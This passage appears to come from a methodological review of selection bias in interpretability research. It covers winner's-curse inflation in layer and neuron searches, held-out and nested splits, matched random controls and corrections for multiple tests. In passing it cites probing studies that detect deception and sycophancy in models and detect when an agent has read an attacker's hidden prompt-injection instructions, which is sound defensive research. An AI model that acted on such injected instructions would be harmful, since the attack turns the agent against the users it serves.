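zᵢ = √ρ × c + √(1 − ρ) × uᵢ.

The shared part c moves all the scores up or down together, so it cannot affect which layer wins, and it averages zero. Only the separate parts uᵢ compete, which gives

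selection optimism = s × √(1 − ρ) × e(L).

The researcher can calculate the correlation from the probes' right and wrong answers. For layers 19 and 20, whose probes disagreed on 14 sentences, it is 0.70. If every pair of layers had this correlation, the ceiling would fall from 4.9 points to about 2.7. Distant layers probably share less of their error than neighboring layers do, so the true ceiling would be between the two figures.

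The shared part remains, though. If the 200 sentences happened to be easy, every layer's accuracy is too high, and an ordinary standard error has to account for that. This would be true even if the researcher had tested only one layer.

A clear winner also reduces the inflation, because a layer that wins in nearly every sample might as well have been named in advance. With two layers there is an exact formula. If the better one leads by a true margin Δ, and the measured difference between them has standard error θ, then

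selection optimism = θ × φ(Δ/θ).

When Δ is zero and the errors are independent, the inflation is 0.56 × s, as before. A lead of two standard errors reduces it by 86%.

With 32 layers, the best layer needs a larger lead because any of the 31 weaker layers could score highest by chance. Suppose one layer has a true accuracy of 80%, the rest have 70%, and the errors on 200 sentences are independent. A weaker layer then outscores the best one about 15% of the time, and the selection optimism is still a little under 2 points. If the best layer's true accuracy is 85%, a weaker layer almost never outscores it, and the optimism is below a tenth of a point.

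Circuit discovery often keeps every component that passes a cutoff, and the inflation then differs between components. If a component's true effect lies exactly at the cutoff, its score averages 0.8 × s too high in the samples where it passes. If the true effect is two standard errors above the cutoff, the excess is only 0.06 × s. If it is two standard errors below, the component rarely passes, but when it does, its score is 2.4 × s too high on average. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in product experiments at Meta, where the bias grows with the sampling variance and the height of the threshold and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. The components that barely passed in a published circuit are therefore likely to have the most inflated scores relative to their noise.

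### Large inflation in brain-recording models

The amount of inflation varies widely across real searches. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) reports a large case. EEG foundation models are networks pretrained on electroencephalography (EEG), electrical recordings from the scalp, and researchers often probe their internal stages to see where useful information is. Jeon and colleagues tested five public models and one of their own on three datasets, each model both as trained and with random weights, for a total of 36 combinations. For each combination, they compared the highest test score at any stage with the test score of the stage that did best on separate validation data.

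Choosing the stage on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. The peak was measured in AUROC (the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one) on two of the datasets and in accuracy on the third.

Selecting the layer on test data rather than validation data also changed conclusions. A common claim is that an intermediate layer holds more usable information than the output layer. A peak picked on the test data can never score below the output layer, because the output layer is one of the candidates. In nine of the 36 combinations, the intermediate peak beat the output layer when selected on test data but scored more than 0.01 below it when selected on validation data. For the public model LuMamba on an Alzheimer's dataset, a lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139. Some peaks were real, though, as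 the intermediate layer stayed ahead under validation selection in 11 combinations, by as much as 0.202.

Jeon and colleagues measured a penalty equal to the best test score minus the test score of the stage that validation chose, so it can never be negative. This is not quite the same as selection optimism, because it also includes the loss from a small validation set, which may choose a stage that really is worse. Both selection optimism and this loss shrink with more data, and the results by dataset fit that. The average penalty was about 0.075 on the Alzheimer's dataset, which had 159 test windows (five-second stretches of recording) from only four people. It was about 0.016 on a dataset with 1,152 windows and 0.011 on one with 2,600. The three datasets also differ in task and difficulty, so this is not a clean test of sample size.

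The number of people may matter more than the number of windows. If the 159 windows were independent, searching over twelve equally good stages would inflate an accuracy of 85% by about 5 points, far less than 19. Windows from the same person resemble one another, so 159 windows from four people provide much less information than 159 independent windows would.

Near-ties in validation scores also made the choice of stage unstable. For LUNA, another public model, Jeon and colleagues estimated the benefit of pretraining on the Alzheimer's data at 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in another, because the two runs selected different stages.

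### Small inflation in a study of letters

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found much less inflation. They probed 16 language models for facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, using 11 tasks with about 800 examples each. They divided the examples into three folds and kept all examples of a word in the same fold so that a probe could not score well by memorizing words. They scored each fold using the layer with the best accuracy on the other two. The best layer overall beat this held-out choice by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

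That agrees fairly well with the formula, which gives a ceiling of about 0.023 for 12 equally good layers with independent errors, 800 examples and an accuracy of 80%. The real layers shared errors and differed in quality, which should make the figure smaller. The EEG study searched about as many candidates, since the same team's own model had twelve stages, so the number of candidates does not explain the difference between the two studies. On the EEG dataset with 2,600 windows, the penalty was about as large as it was here.

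Acharya and colleagues had decided in advance to restate their early results if the optimism exceeded 0.03 and rose with model depth. They were right to be concerned about depth, because their preliminary runs had probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models more chances to score well, and the paper's main claim was about how results change with model size. The final version probes 12 layers in every model. Their estimate still has some leakage, since the probes used to choose a layer for each fold were trained partly on that fold, and they did not run the stricter version that would avoid this.

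The choice of layer can also matter less when layers score similarly. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) looked for signs in a model's activations that a question lacked information needed to answer it. Apart from the embedding layer, where tokens first become vectors, every layer of four models had an AUROC between 0.885 and 0.934. Even the worst of these layers, if chosen in advance, would have scored less than 0.05 below the best. The layer curves had much sharper peaks when probes were tested on subjects absent from their training data. For those tests, the paper reported the best layer for each subject and treated the scores as upper bounds. It concluded that probes often transfer poorly, so any inflation from choosing the best layer would have worked against that conclusion.

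*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) argues that the search could have inflated its results only by a limited amount, because the top three candidate layers of each model differed by less than 0.015 on its measure, a partial correlation. Near-ties alone don't establish this limit, since noise can determine which of the nearly tied layers scores highest. But if each layer's score had a lot of independent noise, the curve of scores across layers would be jagged, so a smooth curve suggests that most of the error is shared. On a separate test split, the selected layers' scores changed by 4.3% on average and 14.1% at most, and they fell in nine of 12 models. If rises and falls were equally likely, nine or more scores would fall about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the search inflated the results somewhat.

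### A search over single neurons

The largest drop comes from Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, who looked for neurons that respond to particular concepts, such as Paris. They measured selectivity with d′ (d-prime), which has the standard definition

d′ = (mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it) / common standard deviation.

If the activations follow bell curves, a d′ of 6 means the two groups hardly overlap, and a cutoff halfway between them would sort 99.9% of sentences correctly. With a d′ of 2, a halfway cutoff would sort about 84% correctly.

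d′ was about 6 on the data used to select the neurons and about 2 on held-out data. Wu and colleagues describe this as roughly halving, but it is a drop of two thirds. Several concepts fell below the level for pseudo-concepts, the null comparison. Wu and colleagues audited 17 models, but these two values come from one representative model and may not be typical of the rest.

A search over neurons has far more candidates than a layer sweep, and concept studies often have few sentences. Suppose the researcher with the imaginary model has eight sentences that mention Paris and eight that do not. For a neuron with no selectivity, the standard error of d′ is about √(2/8), or 0.5, so the best of 524,288 such neurons would have an expected d′ of about 4.74 × 0.5 = 2.4. The real figure would be higher, because d′ divides by a standard deviation estimated from the same 16 sentences. The search therefore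 tends to select neurons whose activations happened to vary little in this sample, as well as those whose means happened to lie far apart.

A huge search can still find a real effect. In the same audit, Wu and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity tracks the size of a number in the prompt. In each of 17 models, they picked the best neuron on one part of the data and measured it on another, where its activity correlated with the number at 0.68 to 0.98. Effects that large would survive any correction for selection. Rankings of attention heads can also be stable, as a later section shows with studies of GPT-2 and vision-language models.

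The same arithmetic applies to leaderboards, which select among whole AI models instead of components. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task programming test. The snapshot included scores for 173 models, two of which tied for first place at 79.2%. If all 173 were equally good and their errors independent, the winning score would be about 4.9 points too high. Xu and colleagues estimated the actual inflation at 0.9 points. It was smaller because only 13 models were in the leading group, and those probably failed many of the same tasks. Still, 0.9 points was more than the typical margin by which a new model took the lead in 2025.

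### Estimating optimism from repeated splits

Nobody knows the true gaps between layers, so the formulas can give an upper bound on the inflation but not a good estimate. A researcher who has kept every layer's score on every sentence can estimate the inflation by repeatedly splitting the sentences. In the film-review study this takes seconds, because the probes were trained on other sentences and the model doesn't have to run again.

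1. Divide the 200 sentences at random into two halves, keeping sentences from the same review together.
2. Pick the best layer on one half. Subtract its accuracy on the other half from its accuracy on the half that picked it.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times and average the differences. Record which layer wins each time.
4. Multiply the average by √(1/2), or about 0.71, because the full sample is twice as large as each half and so has less noise.

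The last step assumes that the leading layers are nearly tied. If one layer is clearly ahead, optimism falls faster than one over the square root of the sample size, so the estimate of optimism will be somewhat too high, which is usually the safer error.

Each repetition must include the whole original search. If the researcher also chose among token positions or random seeds, they must make those choices again in each split. If they tried a layer and dropped it without recording its scores, the calculation can't include that layer, and the estimate will be too low.

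Xu and colleagues used 200 such splits per benchmark to check their own correction. The winner's average error was 2.38 points without the correction and 0.73 points with it. The correction itself uses a bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the existing one with replacement. Each new sample contains m of the N tasks, and the estimate is

√(m/N) × average of (winner's score in the new sample − the same candidate's score in the full sample).

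The method sets the new sample size, m, to N^0.9, so 200 sentences would give new samples of 117. The new samples are smaller because, in full-sized ones, chance gaps between equally good candidates look like real gaps, and the bootstrap can misjudge how often the winner would change. The method treats tasks as independent draws, so it needs the same care with sentences from one review.

Averaging over splits estimates the performance of the search procedure, while a localization claim is about a particular layer or component. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use repeated splits to evaluate searches over prompts. They use one part of the data to weight the candidates on a fixed shortlist and the other part to score them, then average over splits. They stress that the target is the performance of the whole procedure, since different candidates may do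 well in different splits. For the film reviews, the average accuracy on the second halves similarly estimates how well "use the best of 32 layers" works when the layer is chosen using 100 sentences, not how accurate layer 19 is. The splits also reuse the same sentences, so 200 splits are not 200 independent experiments. For their confidence intervals, Zhang and colleagues reweight the individual test items, each of which affects both the choice and the score.

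Suppose the winning layer in the film-review study scores 3.8 points higher on the half of the data used to pick it than on the other half. Multiplying by 0.71 gives an estimated optimism of 2.7 points, which suggests a true accuracy of around 84%. The 2.7 points is an average for searches of this kind, so the optimism in this sample may have been larger or smaller.

How much the study needs to guard against inflation depends on its claim. If the researcher claims only that sentiment is readable somewhere in the middle of the model, 84% supports that as well as 87% does, and a note about the likely inflation may be enough. If a monitoring system needs at least 85%, the corrected estimate of 84% is too low, and the researcher should measure layer 19 again on new data. If layer 19 scored highest in 40% of the splits and layer 20 in 35%, the data do not show that layer 19 is the best, however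 small the inflation is.

Using more sentences in the search would reduce the inflation, but slowly. Xu and colleagues give a rule for the sample size that keeps the expected inflation below a chosen amount. By this rule, a search over 32 equally good layers with accuracies near 87% would need about 4,800 sentences to keep it below one percentage point if the layers' errors are independent, and about 1,450 if their correlation is 0.7. By comparison, measuring layer 19 on 200 new sentences would remove the selection optimism from its estimated accuracy entirely. A later section covers corrections that don't require splitting the data.

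## Choosing components on one set of data and measuring them on another

New sentences give a fair measurement of layer 19 only if they did not influence the choice of that layer. Before setting data aside, though, a researcher should check whether the reported statistic is already independent of the selection. If it is, all the data can be used for both steps. Kriegeskorte and colleagues place the burden of proving this independence on the researcher. Failing to think of a way the selection could bias the result is not proof, because such biases are often hard to foresee.

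### When one data set is enough

A researcher who chooses a layer without using the 200 film-review sentences can measure that layer on all of them. For example, the researcher might choose the middle layer before running any experiments, or take layer 19 from a study of other sentences.

Circularity is harder to judge when the selection and the test make different comparisons on the same data. Suppose a researcher selects neurons that respond strongly to film reviews of any kind, then tests whether those neurons respond more to positive reviews than to negative ones. If A is a neuron's average activation on the positive reviews and B is its average on the negative ones, the researcher selects the neurons with the highest A + B and tests A − B. The weights in these two contrasts, [1, 1] and [1, −1], are orthogonal because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Some researchers have taken this as proof that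 the selection cannot bias the test.

Orthogonal weights do not prove this. The two estimates also have to be uncorrelated from one sample to the next when there is no true difference. For an ordinary least-squares analysis with independent errors of equal variance, the supplement to Kriegeskorte and colleagues' paper gives the condition

c_selᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ c_test = 0,

where c_sel and c_test are the two sets of weights and X is the design matrix, which records the condition that each measurement belongs to. With two types of prompt, XᵀX contains only the number of prompts of each type, so the condition becomes

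1/n_A − 1/n_B = 0.

This holds only when the numbers of positive and negative sentences are equal. With 150 positive and 50 negative sentences, B is the noisier average, so a neuron with a high total by luck usually has it because of B. Selecting on the total therefore favors neurons whose B is too high, which makes A − B too low. The correlation between A + B and A − B is (n_B − n_A)/(n_A + n_B), or −0.5 here. If every neuron had the same true response and the researcher kept the top 1%, A − B would average about 1.3 standard errors below zero. A test at the 5% level would then find a difference in about 24% of the selected neurons, nearly always a preference for negative reviews. Real neurons differ in their true responses, which makes the bias smaller.

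Equal numbers do not always remove the problem. If 100 positive sentences come from 100 reviews and 100 negative ones come from only 20, the negative average is again the noisier one. The full condition allows for this with a matrix S that describes how the errors of different measurements are related:

c_selᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀ S Sᵀ X (XᵀX)⁻¹ c_test = 0.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked the condition on 200,000 simulated recordings of pure noise, keeping the 1% with the highest A + B. The selection left A − B unbiased when the design was balanced and the errors were independent, and biased it when either requirement failed.

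Selecting neurons that respond to anything in the experiment, in either direction, is no safer. That rule discards neurons whose estimated effects are near zero, so the remaining neurons show too many large effects, both positive and negative. There is no such formula for choosing a layer by probe accuracy and then patching it, so in that case getting new sentences is much easier than proving that the selection and measurement are independent.

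### Dividing the data in three

The film-review study needs a third set of data, in addition to the thousand sentences that trained the probes and the 200 that ranked the layers.

1. Fit the probes, or compute a steering vector for each layer, on the first set.
2. Use the second set to choose the layer and anything else that is still open, such as the token position or the strength of steering. Write these choices down.
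3. Score the chosen configuration once on the third set, and report that score.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues allow fitting and selecting on the same set. That works badly here because unrestricted probes on a stream this wide would score perfectly on their training sentences at almost every layer.

The third set no longer gives an independent measurement if the researcher sees a disappointing 83% for layer 19, tries layer 20 on the same sentences and reports the better result. Plotting all 32 layers on the third set does no harm as long as the reported result is the one for the layer chosen beforehand.

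### Repeating the selection in every fold

When labeled examples are scarce, cross-validation lets a researcher use every example for both choosing and testing, but in different rounds. With 200 sentences and no separate training set, a researcher could divide the sentences into five folds of 40. For each fold, the researcher sets those 40 sentences aside and chooses a layer by running a smaller cross-validation within the other 160. The researcher then retrains the probe for the chosen layer on all 160 and scores it on the 40. This is called nested cross-validation because one cross-validation runs inside another. With five inner folds and 32 layers, it requires training 800 probes to choose the layers and five more for the final scores. Training that many probes takes little compute, but nested cross-validation with exact patching effects can take a great deal.

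Choosing the layer once, using all 200 sentences, and then cross-validating the probe at that layer is still circular, because the sentences used to test the probe were also used to choose its layer. The same error produced the 90% accuracy on random numbers in the brain-imaging demonstration.

As with repeated splits, the average score measures the performance of the whole search procedure, not of layer 19. The folds share most of their training sentences, so the spread of the five scores doesn't give a reliable standard error.

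### Keeping related examples together

Two sets of data can share no examples and still not be independent. In brain imaging, the noise in one image carries over to the next, so if alternate images go into different sets, both sets contain much of the same noise. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend assigning whole scanning runs alternately to the two sets instead.

With text, the dependence comes from shared sources, names and templates. Suppose the 200 sentences come from 50 reviews, four from each. If the researcher randomly assigns the sentences to five folds, more than 99% of test sentences will have at least one other sentence from the same review in the training data. A probe could learn a film's title or a critic's favorite phrase and use it to predict the sentiment. A grouped split avoids this by keeping all sentences from a review in the same fold.

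Leakage can also lower the score. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained probes on pairs of functions, each consisting of a function with a security flaw and its fixed version. The two are nearly identical but have opposite labels, so a probe that matched a test function to its twin in the training set would tend to mislabel it. Wiryadi kept each code repository entirely within either the training set or the test set, which also kept the pairs together.

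How broadly to group depends on the claim. Grouping by review supports a claim about new reviews, possibly of the same films, while a claim about new films requires grouping by film. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an unusually strict grouping in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, where they trained probes to detect when an AI agent has just read text containing an attacker's hidden instructions. Their data covered 92 combinations of agent instructions, task environment and attack type. They trained on eight, and their strictest test set contained only the 16 that shared none of those three elements with the training data. When they trained on few examples, the training score rose quickly while the strict test score lagged, which suggests that the probe relied on quirks of the training settings. A random split could have hidden this,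 because the test examples would have had the same quirks.

### What splitting costs

Testing layer 19 on 100 sentences instead of 200 raises the standard error of its accuracy from about 2.4 percentage points to 3.4. Using fewer sentences to choose the layer also makes a wrong choice more likely.

Splitting the data can make a real signal harder to find. Suppose only one of 32 layers carries any signal, errors are independent across layers, and testing every layer on all the data, with a correction for 32 tests, finds the signal 80% of the time. If the researcher instead picks the best layer on half the data and tests only that layer on the other half at the 5% level, the chance of finding the signal falls to about 61%. The researcher picks the wrong layer 28% of the time, and when the choice is right, the test still misses the signal about 15% of the time.

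Kriegeskorte and colleagues view splitting more favorably. In their view, using some of the data for selection gives the researcher a more specific hypothesis, which takes less data to test. The second half does need less data, because the researcher runs one test instead of 32, but in this example that advantage does not make up for the wrong choices in the first half. Splitting does provide an unbiased estimate of the effect size, which the corrected search does not. Nested cross-validation recovers some of the lost power. If a valid analysis still cannot detect the effect, Kriegeskorte and colleagues suggest collecting more data or openly using a looser threshold, such as 0.1 or 0.2. A looser threshold and a circular analysis both produce more false positives, but nobody knows how many more the circular analysis produces.

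### Using the same held-out set many times

Held-out data stay independent only while the researcher does not use the results to change the analysis. Kriegeskorte and colleagues allow unlimited exploration of the first set, provided the researcher never uses any part of the second in another round of exploring and confirming. In practice, a researcher may break this condition by checking the held-out score, adjusting the prompt format, checking again and keeping whatever helped.

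Choosing and scoring on the same data can quickly inflate accuracy. Suppose 51 detectors label sentences by flipping a coin, and a researcher scores each on the same 200 held-out sentences, reverses the answers of every detector that scored below half, and takes a majority vote. The vote will get about 66% of those 200 sentences right, but only about half of any new ones. Reporting the best of the 51 would have given about 58%. Combining many small improvements can therefore inflate a score more than picking one winner, and a researcher who keeps every change that raises the held-out score is combining small improvements.

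In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called the reusable holdout. The researcher never sees the held-out data directly and instead sends each question to an algorithm, which computes the answer on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two answers roughly agree, the algorithm returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the held-out answer with some noise added. The researcher can then reuse the held-out set for a great many questions, as long as only a limited number of them expose a disagreement. The noise reduces precision, so the method suits large held-out sets. With only 200 sentences, it makes more sense to collect another 200.

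### How studies choose layers in practice

Researchers often choose the layer by cross-validation within the training data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, following McKenzie and colleagues. They kept matched pairs of examples in the same fold and also chose the steering layers on training data. At the chosen layers, the cross-validated AUROC was 1.000 for deception, 0.949 for high-stakes situations and 0.940 for sycophancy. On data sets of a different kind, the best probes reached only 0.722, 0.774 and 0.879. Selection probably explains little of this drop, because the best probes still scored at least 0.976 on held-out examples of the original kind.

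The clean split makes these accuracies trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the best-scoring layer is where a behavior becomes readable. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio report layer 12 as the best because their rule took the earliest layer with the top score. Every layer from 11 to 20 scored at least 0.996, so deception is about as readable at layer 20 as at layer 12. This weakens their conclusion that more complex behaviors become readable at later layers, which they based on best layers of 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations.

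Wiryadi used grouped cross-validation to choose the layer, the strength of regularization (a penalty on large probe weights) and the pooling method, which combines the activations of many tokens into one vector. The search covered four pooling methods and three regularization strengths, or 12 configurations per layer. Wiryadi reports both the winning configuration's cross-validated score and its score on 152 held-out functions.

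| Model | Cross-validated AUROC | Held-out AUROC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.841 | 0.846 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.838 | 0.821 | −0.017 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 0.831 | 0.844 | +0.013 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.846 | 0.771 | −0.075 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.846 | 0.787 | −0.059 |

The average drop is 0.027. The two models that tied for the highest cross-validated score had the two lowest held-out scores, so cross-validation would have been a poor way to choose a model. But with 152 functions, the standard error of each held-out score is at least 0.03, so even the two large drops could be partly due to chance.

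For each of their eight models, Dong and colleagues chose the layer with the highest score on the strict test set and reported that same score, which ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. They described the layer as "selected descriptively". These scores are therefore somewhat too high as estimates for new data. The inflation is probably small, because neighboring layers gave similar results and the strict set was large, with 22,691 examples for one model. But those examples came from only 16 combinations of instructions, environment and attack, so they contain less information than the same number of independent examples would. Later experiments used the same layers by default, but the choice of layer could not inflate results on other data. For example, the probe for Qwen3-8B scored 0.965 on 15,147 examples from two other benchmarks. For practical use, Dong and colleagues suggest choosing the layer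 on a small separate calibration set.

All of these studies rely on the researchers to keep away from the test data. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods for finding circuits and features and withholds some of the test data from researchers. Each task has a training set, a validation set for tuning, a public test set for quick checks and a private test set. To get a score on the private test set, researchers upload the circuit they found, or the location of a feature and the function that extracts it, and the organizers run the evaluation.

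In one task, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The private set for this task uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data, so a circuit that works only for certain names should do worse on it. The benchmark also scores circuit-finding methods at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of a model's connections to all of them, so researchers cannot choose the size at which their method scores best.

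Researchers can gradually fit their methods to a private held-out set through repeated submissions if each one returns a score. The risk is greatest for tasks with few examples, such as the benchmark's multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, which has only 260 examples across all its sets.

### Choosing eight attention heads out of 784

A search can also use separate data for successive rounds of selection. In *ObserverBench*, Erramilli (2026) looked for attention heads that help Qwen2.5-7B copy from earlier in its input. Each prompt listed three pairs, such as "A red, B blue, C green", and later repeated one of the letters. Erramilli measured how strongly the model favored the right color over the other two.

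Erramilli wrote 3,072 prompts and assigned them to separate banks before running the model. A rule fixed in advance then removed prompts that the model did not answer correctly by a clear margin, leaving 2,612. Erramilli ranked all 784 heads by how much more attention they paid to the right answer than to the wrong ones, then ablated the top 32 one at a time on a second bank of prompts, replacing each head's output with its average. Eight heads remained after this round, at most two from any layer. The ranking used the lower end of each head's confidence interval instead of its average effect, which penalizes heads with large but noisy effects and so reduces the winner's curse.

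Erramilli then ablated the eight heads together on 256 prompts not used to choose them. The model's preference for the right answer fell by 3.454 logits, compared with 0.170 for eight control heads from the same layers. The 95% interval for the difference was 3.053 to 3.520, so the effect was far too large to be explained by chance.

The procedure does not show that these are the eight most important heads. The ablation round left out the 752 heads outside the top 32, so it would have missed a head that matters but does not attend to the right answer. The result also applies only to prompts that the model already handles well. On unfiltered prompts, the model ranked the right answer first among all possible next tokens only 24% of the time.

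### Localizers borrowed from neuroscience

Neuroscientists still use separate localizer scans despite the 2006 dispute about them, and some researchers have applied the method to language models. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) adapted a contrast that brain researchers use to find language areas. They showed models ordinary sentences and lists of made-up words, selected the units (single dimensions of a layer's activations) whose responses to the two differed most, and called these units the model's language network. Setting them to zero harmed performance on language tests more than zeroing the same number of other units.

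AlKhamissi and colleagues selected and evaluated components on different material, so their analysis was not circular in the usual sense. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object to it for another reason. Language models have a few outlier neurons whose activations are up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences in activation is prone to pick these neurons, and merely storing their values imprecisely can ruin a model's performance. Zeroing them would therefore lower scores on language tests even if they had nothing to do with language. Holding out data does not address this objection, since a neuron that is an outlier on one set of sentences will also be an outlier on another.

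Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, used a similar localizer with a control aimed at this problem. They tested seven models on 67 grammatical phenomena, each with 1,000 pairs of one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. For each phenomenon, they split the pairs into halves and selected, separately in each half, the 1% of units that best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Between 63% and 95% of the selected units were the same in both halves. For the control, they repeated the analysis using only grammatical sentences, half of them randomly labeled ungrammatical. If the method just favored units with extreme activations, it should again have selected the same units in both halves. The overlap was 1.03%, about what random selection would give.

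This is good evidence that the method does not select outliers when there is no real difference to find. But some outliers may really respond differently to ungrammatical sentences. The method would then select them, and zeroing them would still do general damage. The sentences in both random halves also come from the same templates, although Kryvosheieva and colleagues found significant overlap with units selected on other collections of sentences.

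They then selected units on one half of the data and zeroed them while testing the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. Replacing the units with their average activation, a gentler intervention, also did more harm than ablating random units. The drop varied widely between models. It was 20.91 points for the Gemma model, 12.72 for Mistral, about 4 to 5.5 for four others and 0.76 for DeepSeek, which is less than the average for random units. Accuracy did not fall significantly more for phenomena with more consistent units, so finding the same units in both halves of the data is weak evidence of how much the model depends on them.

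## Testing the selected components against controls and correcting for the search

A held-out measurement gives a fair estimate of how much the selected components matter, but it does not show that they matter more than other components. Ablating almost any part of a network usually makes the model a little worse at whatever the researcher is measuring. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed random units, accuracy on grammar fell by 1.68 points, so a one-point drop from zeroing a selected set would be little reason to think that the set handles grammar.

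### Drawing matched random controls

Researchers usually compare the selected components with randomly drawn ones that match them in number, layer or some other property. Matching by layer matters because damage early in a model affects everything computed after it. If a researcher has selected three heads in layer 3, one in layer 10 and one in layer 20, a layer-matched control would draw the same number of heads at random from each of those layers.

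1. Draw three heads from layer 3 and one each from layers 10 and 20, leaving out the selected heads and using no head twice.
2. Measure the drawn set in exactly the same way as the selected set, on the same held-out prompts.
3. Repeat this B times, and count the number of draws, k, whose effect is at least as large as that of the selected set.
4. Compute p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

Adding one to both numbers counts the selected set as one of the draws. If the selected set were another random set, it would be equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 sets, so p would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, this holds for any number of draws, but the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1).

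A comparison with random controls still needs held-out data. If the researcher ranks heads by their measured individual effects and then averages those same measurements, the top five will average at least as high as any random set of five, even in a network where no head affects the behavior.

### Five attention heads in GPT-2

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) applied this method to GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. Each prompt listed four common words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang generated 200 prompts, using half to choose heads and half to test them. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the prompts right, so ablating a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct word, in nats.

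Huang zeroed the heads one at a time and kept the five with the largest effects on the first half. Three were in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in the last layer. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves, with a correlation of 0.974. On the held-out half, ablating one of the five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts the probability of the correct word by about a third. The average was 0.029 nats for random sets of five heads and 0.051 for random sets from the same layers. None of the 1,000 draws of either kind reached 0.412, so p was 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

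These controls required no new model runs, because the effect of a set was the average of its heads' individual effects and Huang already had all 144. Ablating all five heads together would have required new runs for every control set.

To check whether the heads matter specifically for copying, Huang then ablated them on simple addition problems. The log-probability of the correct sum fell by about 0.27 nats, two thirds as much as for copying. The difference between the tasks was 0.139 nats, and 77 of the 1,000 random sets had a difference at least as large, so p was 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to reporting one larger run with 500 prompts per task. In that run, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274. The five heads clearly matter more for copying than most heads do, but the evidence does not support calling them copying heads.

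Selected heads can pass the specificity test. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the same procedure found five heads whose effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

Huang also found a mistake that held-out data and random controls might not reveal. Existing code tried to ablate a head by zeroing a slice of the attention block's output, but the block has already mixed the heads there, so the slice contains a little of every head. The effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap.

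### Correcting for many tests

Huang tested one set of heads. A researcher who instead tests every layer separately has the same problem as the team that scanned the dead salmon. If there is nothing to find, each test at the 0.05 level has a 5% chance of a false positive, and across 32 independent tests the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%.

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. This keeps the familywise error rate at or below 5%, even if the tests are dependent. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

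The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate. It ranks the p-values of the m tests from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank i whose p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and accepts the results from rank 1 through rank i. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some common kinds of positive correlation.

Suppose a sweep of 32 layers gives the five p-values below, and the other 27 are all above 0.05.

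| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cutoff | Holm cutoff | Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.00156 | 0.00156 | 0.00156 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.00156 | 0.00161 | 0.00313 |
| 3 | 0.0025 | 0.00156 | 0.00167 | 0.00469 |
| 4 | 0.0040 | 0.00156 | 0.00172 | 0.00625 |
| 5 | 0.0090 | 0.00156 | 0.00179 | 0.00781 |

One layer is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini-Hochberg. A paper that names a particular layer should control the familywise error rate, since one false positive would make the claim wrong. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a list of candidates for further study, where a few mistakes do little harm. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used it for 330 comparisons of how six language models respond to pressure from users. Of these, 124 remained significant, and at a false discovery rate of 5% we would expect at most about six of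 the 124 to be false.

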